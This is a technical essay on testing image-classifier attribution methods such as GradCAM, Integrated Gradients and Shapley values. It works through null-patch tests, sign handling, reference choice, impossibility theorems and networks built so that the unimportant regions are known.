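Yang and Kim ran the IIR test on their scene classifier, in ten trials of 100 pairs of pictures. GradCAM and Gradient did best. The other methods were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with and without smoothing, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM (the product of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation) and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Most of these failed on more than 80% of the pictures (an IIR below 20%).

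The dog is clearly visible in the example maps from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, so the failures are more than slight excesses over the 10% threshold. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, and a dog pasted into a bamboo forest has many.

Yang and Kim give a different reason for the results of Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which both multiply by pixel values. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.01 and its value rises from 50 to 200, its Gradient × Input score rises from 0.5 to 2, although the network is no more sensitive to it. They therefore question the common practice of multiplying an explanation by the image.

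IIR keeps only positive scores, which probably makes these failures worse. In the earlier two-pixel example, the output had slopes of 2 and −1, and the optimiser raised the pixels by 1 and 2. If both pixels start at zero and the slopes stay the same, Gradient × Input gives them scores of +2 and −2. The signed total is zero, which is correct for the pair, but the positive part is 2. A version of IIR that kept the signs might score these methods much better, though a person looking at a map of positive evidence would still see the dog.

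### Why plain gradients pass one test and fail the other

Gradient is one of the two best methods on IIR but one of the three worst on the null feature metric. The scores' different requirements may be enough to explain this. Gradient maps are often noisy and spread over the whole picture. Suppose such a map gives the dog's region an average of 0.20 per pixel both before and after the dog appears. The change is zero, so the picture passes IIR. Now suppose that on noise Gradient gives the contributing patch 0.24 per pixel and the null patch 0.20. The ratio is 0.20/0.24 = 0.83, close to Gradient's published score, even though the null patch receives the same amount per pixel as the dog did.

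Yang and Kim's model contrast scores also fit this account. The score measures how much more attribution an object receives in a network trained to recognise objects than in one trained to recognise scenes. Gradient scored poorly despite its high IIR. A map that changes little when the dog appears may also change little when the object becomes important to the network.

But the experiments also differed in other ways that could matter. The dog leaves all ten logits almost unchanged, while the null patch strongly activates class b. Some of the internal features that detect b probably also feed into the logit for a, with positive and negative effects that cancel. A correct gradient of a's logit can therefore be large inside the patch. The networks, the backgrounds and how the maps were processed also differed.

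A single experiment could separate these explanations. The tester would compute each map for the noise pictures with and without the null patch, then calculate both scores for the same region. If Gradient still passed on IIR and failed on the null feature metric, the definitions of the scores would explain the contradiction. If it failed both, the patches, the networks or the processing would be the more likely cause. Neither study includes this comparison. GradCAM is the only method that did well in both, so its result depends least on the choice of test.

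### Vision transformers and newer methods

Both studies used convolutional networks, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either test on vision transformers, which split an image into small squares called tokens and exchange information between them through attention. Two benchmarks from 2026 give reason to expect different results on transformers. One of them, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), compares 13 attribution methods on both kinds of network. It finds that methods that do well on convolutional networks often do much worse on transformers, and that some rankings reverse.

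*HiLRP* (2026) covered 14 methods and 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers. GradCAM needs the network to end with a spatial grid of features, which some architectures lack. Attention Rollout, which was designed for transformers, is computed from the network's attention weights and needs them to be in a particular form. GradCAM's good scores from 2019 and 2022 therefore do not guarantee that it will be reliable on a transformer.

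Neither benchmark includes a null-patch test. Both rely on removing pixels, comparing maps with the location of objects, and checking how stable or concentrated the maps are. One of the removal measures, Faithfulness Correlation, compares the attribution of groups of pixels with the change in output when those pixels are replaced. *HiLRP* found that this measure's scores were indistinguishable from noise wherever it could be calculated, so an independent check such as a null patch would be particularly useful.

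Repeating the test on a vision transformer would require aligning the patches with the model's token grid. Many vision transformers use tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. A 50 by 50 patch cannot line up with such a grid, so tokens at its edges contain both patch and noise, and a method that scores whole tokens cannot separate the two. A 48 by 48 patch aligned with the grid covers exactly nine tokens, so the tester could add up their scores without including any that mix patch and noise. The layout should also leave at least one row of noise tokens between the null patch and the contributing patch.

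## When attribution to the patch is not an error

A poor score in either test shows that a saliency map responds to the patch. That response is a mistake only if the correct attribution is close to zero. For several methods, it is well away from zero even when the patch meets the null condition exactly.

### Three correct answers for one patch

In the earlier function f(a, p) = 3a + 4ap(1 − p), p is a null player because the output is 3a whether p is 1 or 0.

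Gradient takes the slopes at the finished picture, (1, 1). The slope in a is 3 + 4p(1 − p) = 3, and the slope in p is 4a(1 − 2p) = −4. The second slope reflects a real effect, since fading p from 1 to 0.99 raises the output from 3 to about 3.04.

Integrated Gradients, with (0, 0) as the reference, averages these slopes along the straight line on which a and p both equal t, as t goes from 0 to 1. Each variable changes by 1 in total, so the averages are the attributions:

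p: ∫₀¹ 4t(1 − 2t) dt = 2 − 8/3 = −2/3

a: ∫₀¹ [3 + 4t(1 − t)] dt = 3 + 2 − 4/3 = 11/3

Patch p adds 0 − 0 = 0 if it joins first and 3 − 3 = 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Patch a adds 3 in either order, so its Shapley value is 3.

| Method | Score of a | Score of p | Size of p's score relative to a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | −4 | 1.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11/3 | −2/3 | 0.18 |
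| Shapley value | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is exact, but if a tester took absolute values, this gradient would have a worse null feature ratio than any method in the published test.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both divide the same total of 3 and differ only in the routes they use. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a family of path methods, each of which adds up the slopes along a route from the reference to the picture. The Shapley value averages over the routes that switch features on one at a time. With two patches there are two such routes, along the edges of a square, and p has no net effect on either. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, which passes through partly faded pictures that don't correspond to any coalition. The slope for p is positive on the first half of the diagonal, contributing 1/6, and negative on the second half, contributing −5/6.

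Sundararajan and colleagues chose the diagonal because, as they prove, it is the only single route that always gives equal credit to two variables with interchangeable roles and equal values.

### What Integrated Gradients guarantees

*Null importance* states a lemma that Integrated Gradients gives a feature a score of zero if the function is constant in that feature along the path from the reference to the picture. In the example, the function's slope in p along the path is 4t(1 − 2t), which is zero only at t = 0 and t = ½. The lemma therefore does not apply, and p's score of −2/3 does not violate it.

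The converse of the lemma is false, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. If the reference is moved to (1, 0), so that a is present throughout, the attribution to p is ∫₀¹ 4(1 − 2t) dt = 0. But the output rises from 3 to 4 along that path and then falls back to 3, so the function does depend on p.

*Null importance* concludes from cases like these that researchers should judge a method against the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect. By that standard, a null patch is a fair test of a method meant to estimate Shapley values over patches, but a poor test of Gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes.

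Khakzar and colleagues reply that proofs may not hold in practice, so only an experiment can show whether the finished software obeys an axiom. This is a good reason to run experiments, but the experiment has to compare the software's output with what its formula implies.

For Integrated Gradients, a tester can check for approximation error by adding up the attributions. A computer replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points, but the attributions should still add up to the change in output. With only two points, t = ½ and t = 1, p gets −2 and a gets 3.5, so the total is 1.5 instead of 3. With 100 evenly spaced points, the total is 2.98 and p gets −0.69. If the total is right and the null patch still gets attribution, that attribution is probably the correct value of the integral.

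DeepSHAP seems to have less of an excuse, since it aims at Shapley values. But it works on pixels, and the null condition treats the patch as one player. Suppose the patch consists of two pixels, p and q, and the output is

f(a, p, q) = 3a + 4ap(1 − q).

The output is 3a when both pixels are present or both are absent, so the patch is null as a unit. The output is 7 when a and p are present but q is absent. Averaging over all six orders in which a, p and q can join gives a Shapley value of 11/3 for a, 2/3 for p and −4/3 for q. The patch's total is −2/3, the same value that Integrated Gradients gave the single null patch earlier. Even exact pixel-level Shapley values would therefore put attribution on this patch, whether or not their signs are kept.

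A highlighted patch can still mislead people, which is why Yang and Kim chose a recognisable dog. But if the calculation is correct, the mistake lies in how people read the map, and a better implementation of the same method will not prevent it.

### Effects that cancel inside the patch

The attribution can be correct for every pixel and still look bad when a tester adds it up. Take

f(a, p, q) = 3a + 2p − 2q,

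with all three present and a reference of zero. The pixels p and q form a null patch, since adding both changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0 whether or not a is present. The function is linear, so Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all agree: 3 for a, 2 for p and −2 for q.

The signed attributions on the patch sum to zero, as the axiom requires. With absolute values, the patch holds (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 2) = 4/7, or 57%, of the map. With positive values only, it holds 2/5, or 40%. Both shares come entirely from how the tester handles the signs, not from an error in the methods.

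Whether trained networks contain much cancellation is an empirical matter, and Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, offer some evidence. In their definition, one set of features counteracts another if adding it reverses at least part of the change that the other set produced. Two sets are in conflict if either counteracts the other. For a linear model this reduces to pairs of features that push the output in opposite directions, such as p and q above. (The contributing patch a also conflicts with q.)

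Their main example is a single unit in a network that predicts heart attacks:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂).

Here x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are present, the output is ReLU(−0.1) = 0. If x₂ were 0, the output would be 0.9. The unit is off around (1, 1), so Gradient gives both features zero. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) does the same, because the unit is off along the whole straight path to (1, 1).

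If x₁ and x₂ were two pixels of a patch, the patch would be null, since the output is 0 with both pixels and with neither. The two gradient methods would get a perfect score. Pixel-level Shapley values would be 0.45 and −0.45, and a score based on absolute values would count them as attribution to a null feature. Dejl and colleagues judge the same numbers the opposite way. They consider it a defect when a method gives zero to a feature that another feature has counteracted, and they call such a conflict "hidden".

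They built an attribution method, CAFE, to correct it. CAFE keeps separate positive and negative scores for every feature. At its most conflict-sensitive setting, it must give x₁ a score with a magnitude of at least 0.9 and x₂ a score of the opposite sign. A null-patch test that ignored signs would penalise CAFE for doing what its designers intended.

In networks trained on seven tabular datasets, Dejl and colleagues found that on average 49% of the neurons in multilayer perceptrons and 30% of those in a type of transformer were in conflict, meaning that they were inactive but had non-zero inputs. As described, this count could include neurons whose inputs all push them the same way, so the true share may be lower. The networks were also trained on data about people and places, not images. The figures suggest that cancellation is common enough to worry about, but they do not measure how much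 of it a typical null patch contains.

A tester can report both the patch's signed total attribution and its total positive attribution. If the signed total is near zero and the positive total is large, the patch's pixels affect the output individually, but their effects cancel when combined.

### The gradient can turn while the output stays fixed

A fixed network has a fixed formula for the gradient, but the gradient's value depends on the picture. Yang and Kim treat the gradient itself as fixed, so their reasoning does not support their expectation that adding the dog will leave the attribution in its region about the same.

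The function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² equals 1 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, which is one of its level sets. At (1, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), so a gradient map attributes the output entirely to the first pixel. The output stays at 1 along the quarter circle from there to (0, 1), but at (0, 1) the gradient is (0, 2), and the map attributes the output entirely to the second pixel.

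The gradient always points at right angles to the level set, so it turns as fast as the level set curves. On a circle of radius 100, moving the same distance of about 1.57 would turn the gradient by less than one degree. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, prove a general bound for smooth networks. After scaling each gradient to length 1, the difference between the gradients at two nearby points on a level set is at most

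(largest curvature) × (distance between the points along the level set).

On the unit circle the difference is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the bound is 1 × 1.57. In a ReLU network the level sets consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite and the gradient can turn abruptly. The distance along a strongly curved level set can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two pictures that look identical may be far apart along the level set.

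Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the effect is large in practice. They took a photograph and a target map, such as the explanation of a different photograph, and optimised a small change δ to minimise

‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation and g is the network's output. In one example, the picture still shows a dog and the map shows a cat. They repeated this on 100 ImageNet pictures for each of six methods, including Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, with a VGG-16 network. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. A person could hardly see the difference between the pictures.

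The second term of this loss serves the same purpose as the first term of Yang and Kim's. The dog is also a much larger change than these changes, so the gradient can change direction more, and an explanation that changes when the dog appears may correctly describe the gradient at the new picture. But Dombrowski and colleagues searched for changes that would alter the map, and the loss used to make the dog ignores the map. Their experiment therefore shows that the map can change while the output stays the same, but not that it usually does.

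The published results suggest that curvature was not the main problem in the dog test. A turning gradient should affect the Gradient method most directly, yet Gradient was one of the two best methods. SmoothGrad, whose averaging evens out sharp turns, did worse.

A tester can check this more directly with a remedy from Dombrowski and colleagues, who compute the explanation on a copy of the network that replaces every ReLU with softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^{βx}). Softplus closely approximates ReLU when β is large and rounds off its corner when β is small. The curvature bound is proportional to β, and values around 1 largely restored the original maps. The smoothed map needs one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad. If a null patch fades from the map as β falls, the highlighting probably came from sharp local turns. But the smoothed map describes a slightly different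 network, so it cannot prove that the original map was wrong.

### A reference that the test did not use

Users of Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP choose their own reference input. If that input differs from the one used to define the null patch, the correct attribution to the patch may not be zero.

Suppose two pixels have slopes of 2 and −1, and both have the value 0.5 in the noise. A patch changes them to 0.6 and 0.7. The effect on the output is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0, so the patch is null relative to the noise. With black (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives the patch an attribution of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.5. This is correct, because replacing the patch with black would lower the output by 0.5.

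The noise that the patch covered would also have received 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting the attribution for plain noise in the same place would remove the whole mismatch in this linear example, but probably only part of it in a real network.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show how much the reference can matter. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network that takes the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to compensate. The two networks give the same output and the same gradients for every digit.

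For example, a white pixel with a weight of 2 has a value of 1 in the first network, so it contributes 2. In the second network its value is 0, and the adjusted constant adds the 2 instead. With zero as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel (1 − 0) × 2 = 2 in the first network and (0 − 0) × 2 = 0 in the second. With black as the reference, it gives 2 in both, because black is −1 in the second network. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in the full maps. But when they shifted the pictures by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every reference they tried, including black.

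The same problem arises with ImageNet, where many programs subtract the average colour from each picture before passing it to the network. A reference of "zero" then means black if the user sets it before the subtraction and a uniform average colour if the user sets it afterwards.

Khakzar and colleagues answer the general objection by saying that they enforce nullness relative to their reference. This settles whether the patch is null, but whether its attribution should be zero also depends on whether the method uses the same noise as its reference. Interpreting scores from Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP therefore requires knowing which reference produced them. The objection does not apply to Gradient or Guided Backpropagation, which take no reference.

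### Artificial pictures and easy tests

A method might also fail on patches in noise and work well on photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues were sceptical of attribution experiments for a related reason. They could not devise one that showed whether a bad result came from artefacts of altering the data, a faulty model or a faulty attribution method.

With a null patch, it doesn't matter whether the network behaves sensibly, because the tester measures what the network does with and without the patch. Artefacts remain, however, because two bright patches on random noise are unlike anything in the training set, and the network may combine them in an unusual way.

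Another experiment by Dejl and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. They trained a convolutional network on pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, in which both digits indicated the label. When they replaced the lower digit with a random one, so that the two indicated different labels, CAFE's measure of conflict inside the network tended to rise. Replacing the lower digit with a picture of clothing reduced the largest logit by a similar amount, but without the same rise in conflict. A picture with a null patch that activates class b next to a contributing patch for class a resembles the mismatched digits, so it may well contain more cancellation than a photograph with one main object.

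Yang and Kim defend artificial tests with a different argument. They concede that a method that does well on their pictures may still fail on real ones. But they consider their pictures an easier test, and a method that fails on them is likely to fail on real pictures too.

They wrote this about their dataset of objects pasted into scenes, where it is fairly convincing, but it applies less well to optimised patches. Two patches on noise are simpler than a street scene in that there are few features to tell apart. But an optimiser has adjusted thousands of pixel values until their combined effect vanished, which can make the patches harder for a method to handle than an ordinary photograph. A failure on null patches is therefore a good reason to distrust a method on photographs, but not a reliable estimate of how often it will fail there.

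### Maps that find nothing and cues that look null

The errors described so far cause the test to penalise methods that may be right. The test can also give good scores to methods that are wrong, because it penalises attribution only to the patch.

A blank map gives 0/0 in both published scores, but a nearly blank one avoids the division by zero. If a map marks only one pixel, inside a 50 by 50 contributing patch, its null feature ratio is a perfect 0, although it leaves out the patch's other 2,499 pixels. A method that always highlights the position of the contributing patch, whatever the network computes, would score equally well. Moving the patches and explaining several classes would expose that method, but not necessarily one that produces nearly blank maps.

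Redundant evidence causes trouble in the other direction, because a feature that matters can look null. Let the scenery s and the dog d each be sufficient for the output:

f(s, d) = min(1, s + d).

With both features present, the output is 1, and removing the dog leaves it at 1. The dog would therefore pass as null if we checked only the complete picture. But adding the dog alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value is ½. Integrated Gradients also gives it ½, because the output along the diagonal is min(1, 2t), which rises until t = ½ and then stays flat. Gradient gives both features zero.

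For this reason, Khakzar and colleagues reject a definition of importance based on one removal. In the example, that definition would assign zero to both features and leave the whole output unexplained. Their own null patches pass a second check on plain noise, which would detect the dog's effect in this function. Yang and Kim do not check their dog this way, so some of the methods that failed their test could, in principle, have been attributing the output to a redundant cue.

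This seems unlikely to explain many of the failures. The dog would have to duplicate evidence already in the landscape while leaving all ten logits nearly unchanged, and logits have no upper limit, unlike the example, where the limit is 1. Masking parts of the landscape would show whether this happens.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more fundamental doubt about what anyone can learn from certain attributions, even when they are exact. Its theorem covers methods with two properties.

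- A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the picture and the average output for the reference. (The reference may be one image or a whole distribution of them.)
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Gradient is not complete, and the theorem does not apply to it.

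The user in the theorem wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. For example, the user may want to decide whether the output stays constant or rises. The user sees only the attribution and answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly saying that the output rises, and specificity is the chance of correctly saying that it stays constant, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

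specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses "rises" 30% of the time achieves the same result, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the picture be x = 1, the reference x = 0 and δ = 0.2. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Suppose f is flat at 0 between 0.8 and 1.2, and a straight line connects this section to a value we choose at x = 0. If f(0) = 0, the attribution is 0, and if f(0) = −5, it is 5. Now suppose f rises as x − 1 between 0.8 and 1.2 instead. Since f(1) is still 0, the same two choices of f(0) again give attributions of 0 and 5. The attribution depends on the value of f at the reference, far from the picture, and doesn't help distinguish the flat function from the rising one. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

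The theorem assumes that the feature can take values outside the small range that interests the user, and that the reference puts some weight on such values, as a black reference usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the picture with linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Finally, it assumes that the user knows nothing about the training data or training procedure that would rule out some of these models.

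That last assumption leaves open whether trained networks are as bad as the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all five methods were about as good as guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about patches because the experiments changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier.

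Null-patch tests can still be useful despite the theorem, because it deals with small changes near the picture, while a null patch is either present or absent. If the patch is the only difference between the picture and the reference, a complete method must attribute zero to it, because the output does not change. With a second patch in the picture, completeness fixes only the sum of the two attributions, which is how Integrated Gradients could give 11/3 and −2/3 in the first example.

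The theorem does limit what we can conclude from a good score. In that example the exact Shapley value of p is zero but the slope is −4, so it would be a mistake to take the zero to mean that small changes to p are safe. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that similarly took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the benefit to patients.

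They also prove that Gradient can be used to answer the local question perfectly if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Gradient is therefore better than Integrated Gradients for this purpose, although it did worse on null patches. Which method is better depends on the change the user cares about.

### Querying the network directly

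Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the task precisely and then run the model on altered inputs. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, the user can try n random values of it and say "yes" if any of them moves the output by more than a chosen amount ε. This never raises a false alarm when the output is constant. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a real dependence is at least

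1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give a 90% chance.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with a probability above 90%, whether a 5% change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1%. Testing all 2,500 pixels of a patch this way would be infeasible.

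The effect of removing a whole region is much easier to test. A null-patch experiment has a known answer only because the tester has already run the network with and without the patch. A doctor who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark in an X-ray can do the same by replacing the watermark and comparing the outputs. An attribution map is most useful when nobody yet knows which region to replace.

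## Other ways to make regions known to be unimportant

An optimised patch always has some residual effect, and its individual pixels can matter even when the patch as a whole does not. Both problems arise because the tester has to work with a network that processes every pixel. A tester who can alter the network, or choose one with a suitable first layer, can obtain a region or pattern that has exactly no effect. Researchers have also trained networks on pictures in which some region carries no information about the label. This is easy to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the region.

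### Cutting the connections

Removing every path from a region to the output gives the strongest guarantee that the region is unimportant. The region is then a structural null, meaning that the network has no working connection through which it can affect the output. It is also a global functional null for that output, so its pixels are null individually and together for any reference input.

Rao introduced a test of this kind, called DiFull, on two small networks. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended it to the larger VGG19 and ResNet152. DiFull improves on an older test that arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and explains the class of one of them. The localisation score is

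(positive attribution in the correct cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid),

so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. In the older test, the network processes the whole grid and averages its class scores over all positions. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the second dog can raise the logit for the first breed, and a map that marks both dogs may be correct.

DiFull avoids this by running the convolutional layers on each cell separately and giving each cell its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into logits. This has the same effect as setting a filter's weights to zero wherever the filter would overlap a neighbouring cell. Blacking out the other cells would give a weaker guarantee, because the network could still respond to the shape and position of the black squares.

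For each method, Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions on grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The bottom-right cell always repeated the class of the top-left cell, so it contained the features that the top-left logit responds to, even though it was not connected to that logit.

Methods that send a signal back to the pixels, including Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, localised almost perfectly. Most methods based on activations, including GradCAM, also marked the second cell containing the repeated class. GradCAM averages each channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the channel's whole activation map by that average. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 in both cells of the repeated class, and a gradient of 0.8 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. The average gradient is 0.2, so GradCAM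 gives both cells 0.2 and has a localisation score of 0.5. Layer-CAM multiplies the activation by the gradient at each position, so it gives the top-left cell 0.8 and that second cell 0. It was the only activation method that avoided the error.

Two more methods change the picture and record the output. Occlusion, which covers one small square at a time, did well because covering a disconnected cell cannot change the logit. RISE, which did poorly, uses random masks that hide many places at once, so its scores for pixels in a disconnected cell also reflect whatever else the same masks left visible.

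These results nearly reverse the ranking on the 2022 optimised patches, where GradCAM came second of nine methods and Gradient came seventh. By the chain rule, a logit's slope with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes a product of weights. If every path contains a zero weight, the slope is zero for every picture, so Integrated Gradients, which averages these slopes, is zero too. An optimised patch has no such zeros blocking its paths, so its pixels can have large slopes that cancel only when added together.

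GradCAM's reversal probably has a different cause. The 2022 null patch activated a different class from the contributing patch, so the two patches would mostly have used different channels, which GradCAM can weight differently. In DiFull, the two cells use the same channels and differ only in position, which GradCAM averages out.

A perfect DiFull score is weak evidence for a gradient method, because the score follows from the chain rule and a map that scattered attribution at random inside the correct cell would also score 1. In the older test, where all four cells are connected, most of these methods were nearly as likely to put positive attribution outside the correct cell as inside it when explaining the input pixels.

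Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, also did well. But Rao and colleagues warn that its result depends on how the network computes its function. Suppose a network calculates x₁ as (x₁ + x₂) − x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. The output does not depend on x₂, and its gradient with respect to x₂ is 1 − 1 = 0. A version of LRP that follows only positive contributions ignores the subtraction, assigns the whole output to the sum x₁ + x₂, and splits it equally between the two inputs, so x₂ gets a score of 0.5. For such methods, the guarantee that a region is unimportant is safest when the network has no connections from that region to the output.

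DiFull needs about as much computation as the older grid test. Its main drawback is that it tests a modified network instead of the one people use. A variant called DiPart keeps the separate heads but runs the convolutional layers on the whole grid. This is more natural, but features near a border can then draw on the neighbouring cell, so the guarantee is only partial.

### Setting the weights by hand

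With DiFull, we know which cells cannot affect the output, but not which pixels matter in the remaining cell. In *AttributionLab*, Yang Zhang and colleagues choose all the network's weights themselves, so they know whether each pixel matters.

Their main network finds which of several colours covers the most pixels. It begins by checking whether a whole number x is greater than i:

[x > i] = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

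This equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting [x > N] from [x > N − 1] gives a unit that equals 1 only when x = N. For a colour with red, green and blue values (R, G, B), the network adds three such units and subtracts 2:

ReLU([r = R] + [g = G] + [b = B] − 2).

An orange pixel with values (255, 127, 0) gives 3 − 2 = 1 in the detector for that colour. A pixel that differs in one value gives 2 − 2 = 0. The following layers add up the detections, so each logit is the number of pixels of one colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

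In this test, saliency methods explain the probability of a colour after softmax. Pixels of that colour raise the probability, pixels of the other target colours lower it, and background pixels have no effect. Zhang and colleagues can therefore check the sign of an attribution as well as its location. Their precision measure is the share of a map's attribution that falls on relevant pixels, so a precision of 0.6 means that 40% falls on irrelevant ones. They combine it with recall, the share of the relevant area that the map covers, and require a combined score of at least 0.5.

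DeepSHAP passed when the test ignored signs but failed when positive and negative contributions were tested separately. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. LIME passed when Segment Anything divided the picture into segments but failed when Felzenszwalb's algorithm did. GradCAM and information bottleneck attribution passed on positive contributions, measured against an answer key blurred to allow for their coarse maps. Extremal Perturbation also passed, but with low precision, because its masks included pixels that did not support the output. It had the best score of the nine methods on the optimised patches, so a good score on those patches does not guarantee precise maps elsewhere.

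Integrated Gradients failed with black as the reference and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20). Part of this improvement is automatic, because Integrated Gradients always gives zero attribution to pixels that match the reference.

A second version of the network has extra channels to mimic the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. These channels respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers through random weights. Zhang and colleagues used this version to examine tests that score attribution methods by inserting or removing pixels, comparing each test's ranking of the methods with the ranking from the known answer.

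| Pixel-based test | Rank correlation with the known answer, original network | With random responses to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar replacement colours made all three tests less reliable, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the truth. This is a good reason to check an optimised patch with several replacement values.

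If a method is supposed to work on every network of some type, one failure on a hand-built network of that type refutes that claim, while a pass shows only that the method works on the network tested. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they did not build a transformer. A network that counts colours also has few of the overlapping features that make classifications of photographs hard to explain.

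### Patterns that the first layer removes

Some trained networks ignore part of their input exactly, without any changes to their weights. A vision transformer multiplies the pixel values in each of its square tokens by a fixed matrix to get a list of numbers called an embedding. If the embedding is shorter than the list of pixel values, some changes to the pixel values don't affect it.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, measured how much of an image patch a vision transformer's embedding ignores. In the base-sized model, the embedding matrix turns the 3,072 colour values of a 32 by 32 pixel patch into 768 numbers. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions therefore leave the embedding unchanged. These directions span the matrix's null space, so adding any combination of them to the patch has no effect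 on any later layer or logit.

| Model | Square | Values per square | Embedding length | Null directions per square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-large | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

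A 224 by 224 picture has 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. With squares of this size, ViT-base ignores 112,896 of the picture's 150,528 dimensions, or three quarters. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, it ignores almost none. The argument does not help with ResNet-50 either, because its first layer expands the 150,528 input values to 802,816.

One calculation removes the part of a visible pattern that the first layer responds to. Suppose the layer returns only the sum of two pixels, and the tester wants to add (4, 0) to them. The layer responds to the part (2, 2), which raises the sum by 4. The tester therefore adds only the remainder, (2, −2), which leaves the sum unchanged. Liu and colleagues embossed a conference logo on photographs this way. The predicted classes all stayed the same, and the confidence changed by only about 0.0001.

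The guarantee depends on valid pixel values. If the first pixel is at 254, adding 2 exceeds the limit of 255, and clipping the result to 255 changes the sum by 1. Rounding the picture to whole numbers can cause similar small errors.

Liu and colleagues studied robustness and did not score saliency maps, but we can predict from the algebra how several methods would respond. The embedding is the same with and without the pattern, so the Gradient map does not change, but the Gradient × Input map does. If the logit rises by 3 for each unit of the sum, both pixels have a slope of 3, and adding (2, −2) changes their scores by +6 and −6. Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference behaves in the same way, because the pattern has no effect anywhere along its path. A tester who adds up signed scores over the square would find no change, while one who keeps only positive scores would see the logo appear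 in the map.

This makes the null space a useful check on the test with the dog in a landscape. The pattern has no residual effect on the output and the gradient cannot change direction, so any remaining difference between Gradient and the methods that multiply by pixel values must come from the multiplication. However, only the added pattern is null, and replacing the whole square with noise could change the output because the square underneath the pattern still affects it.

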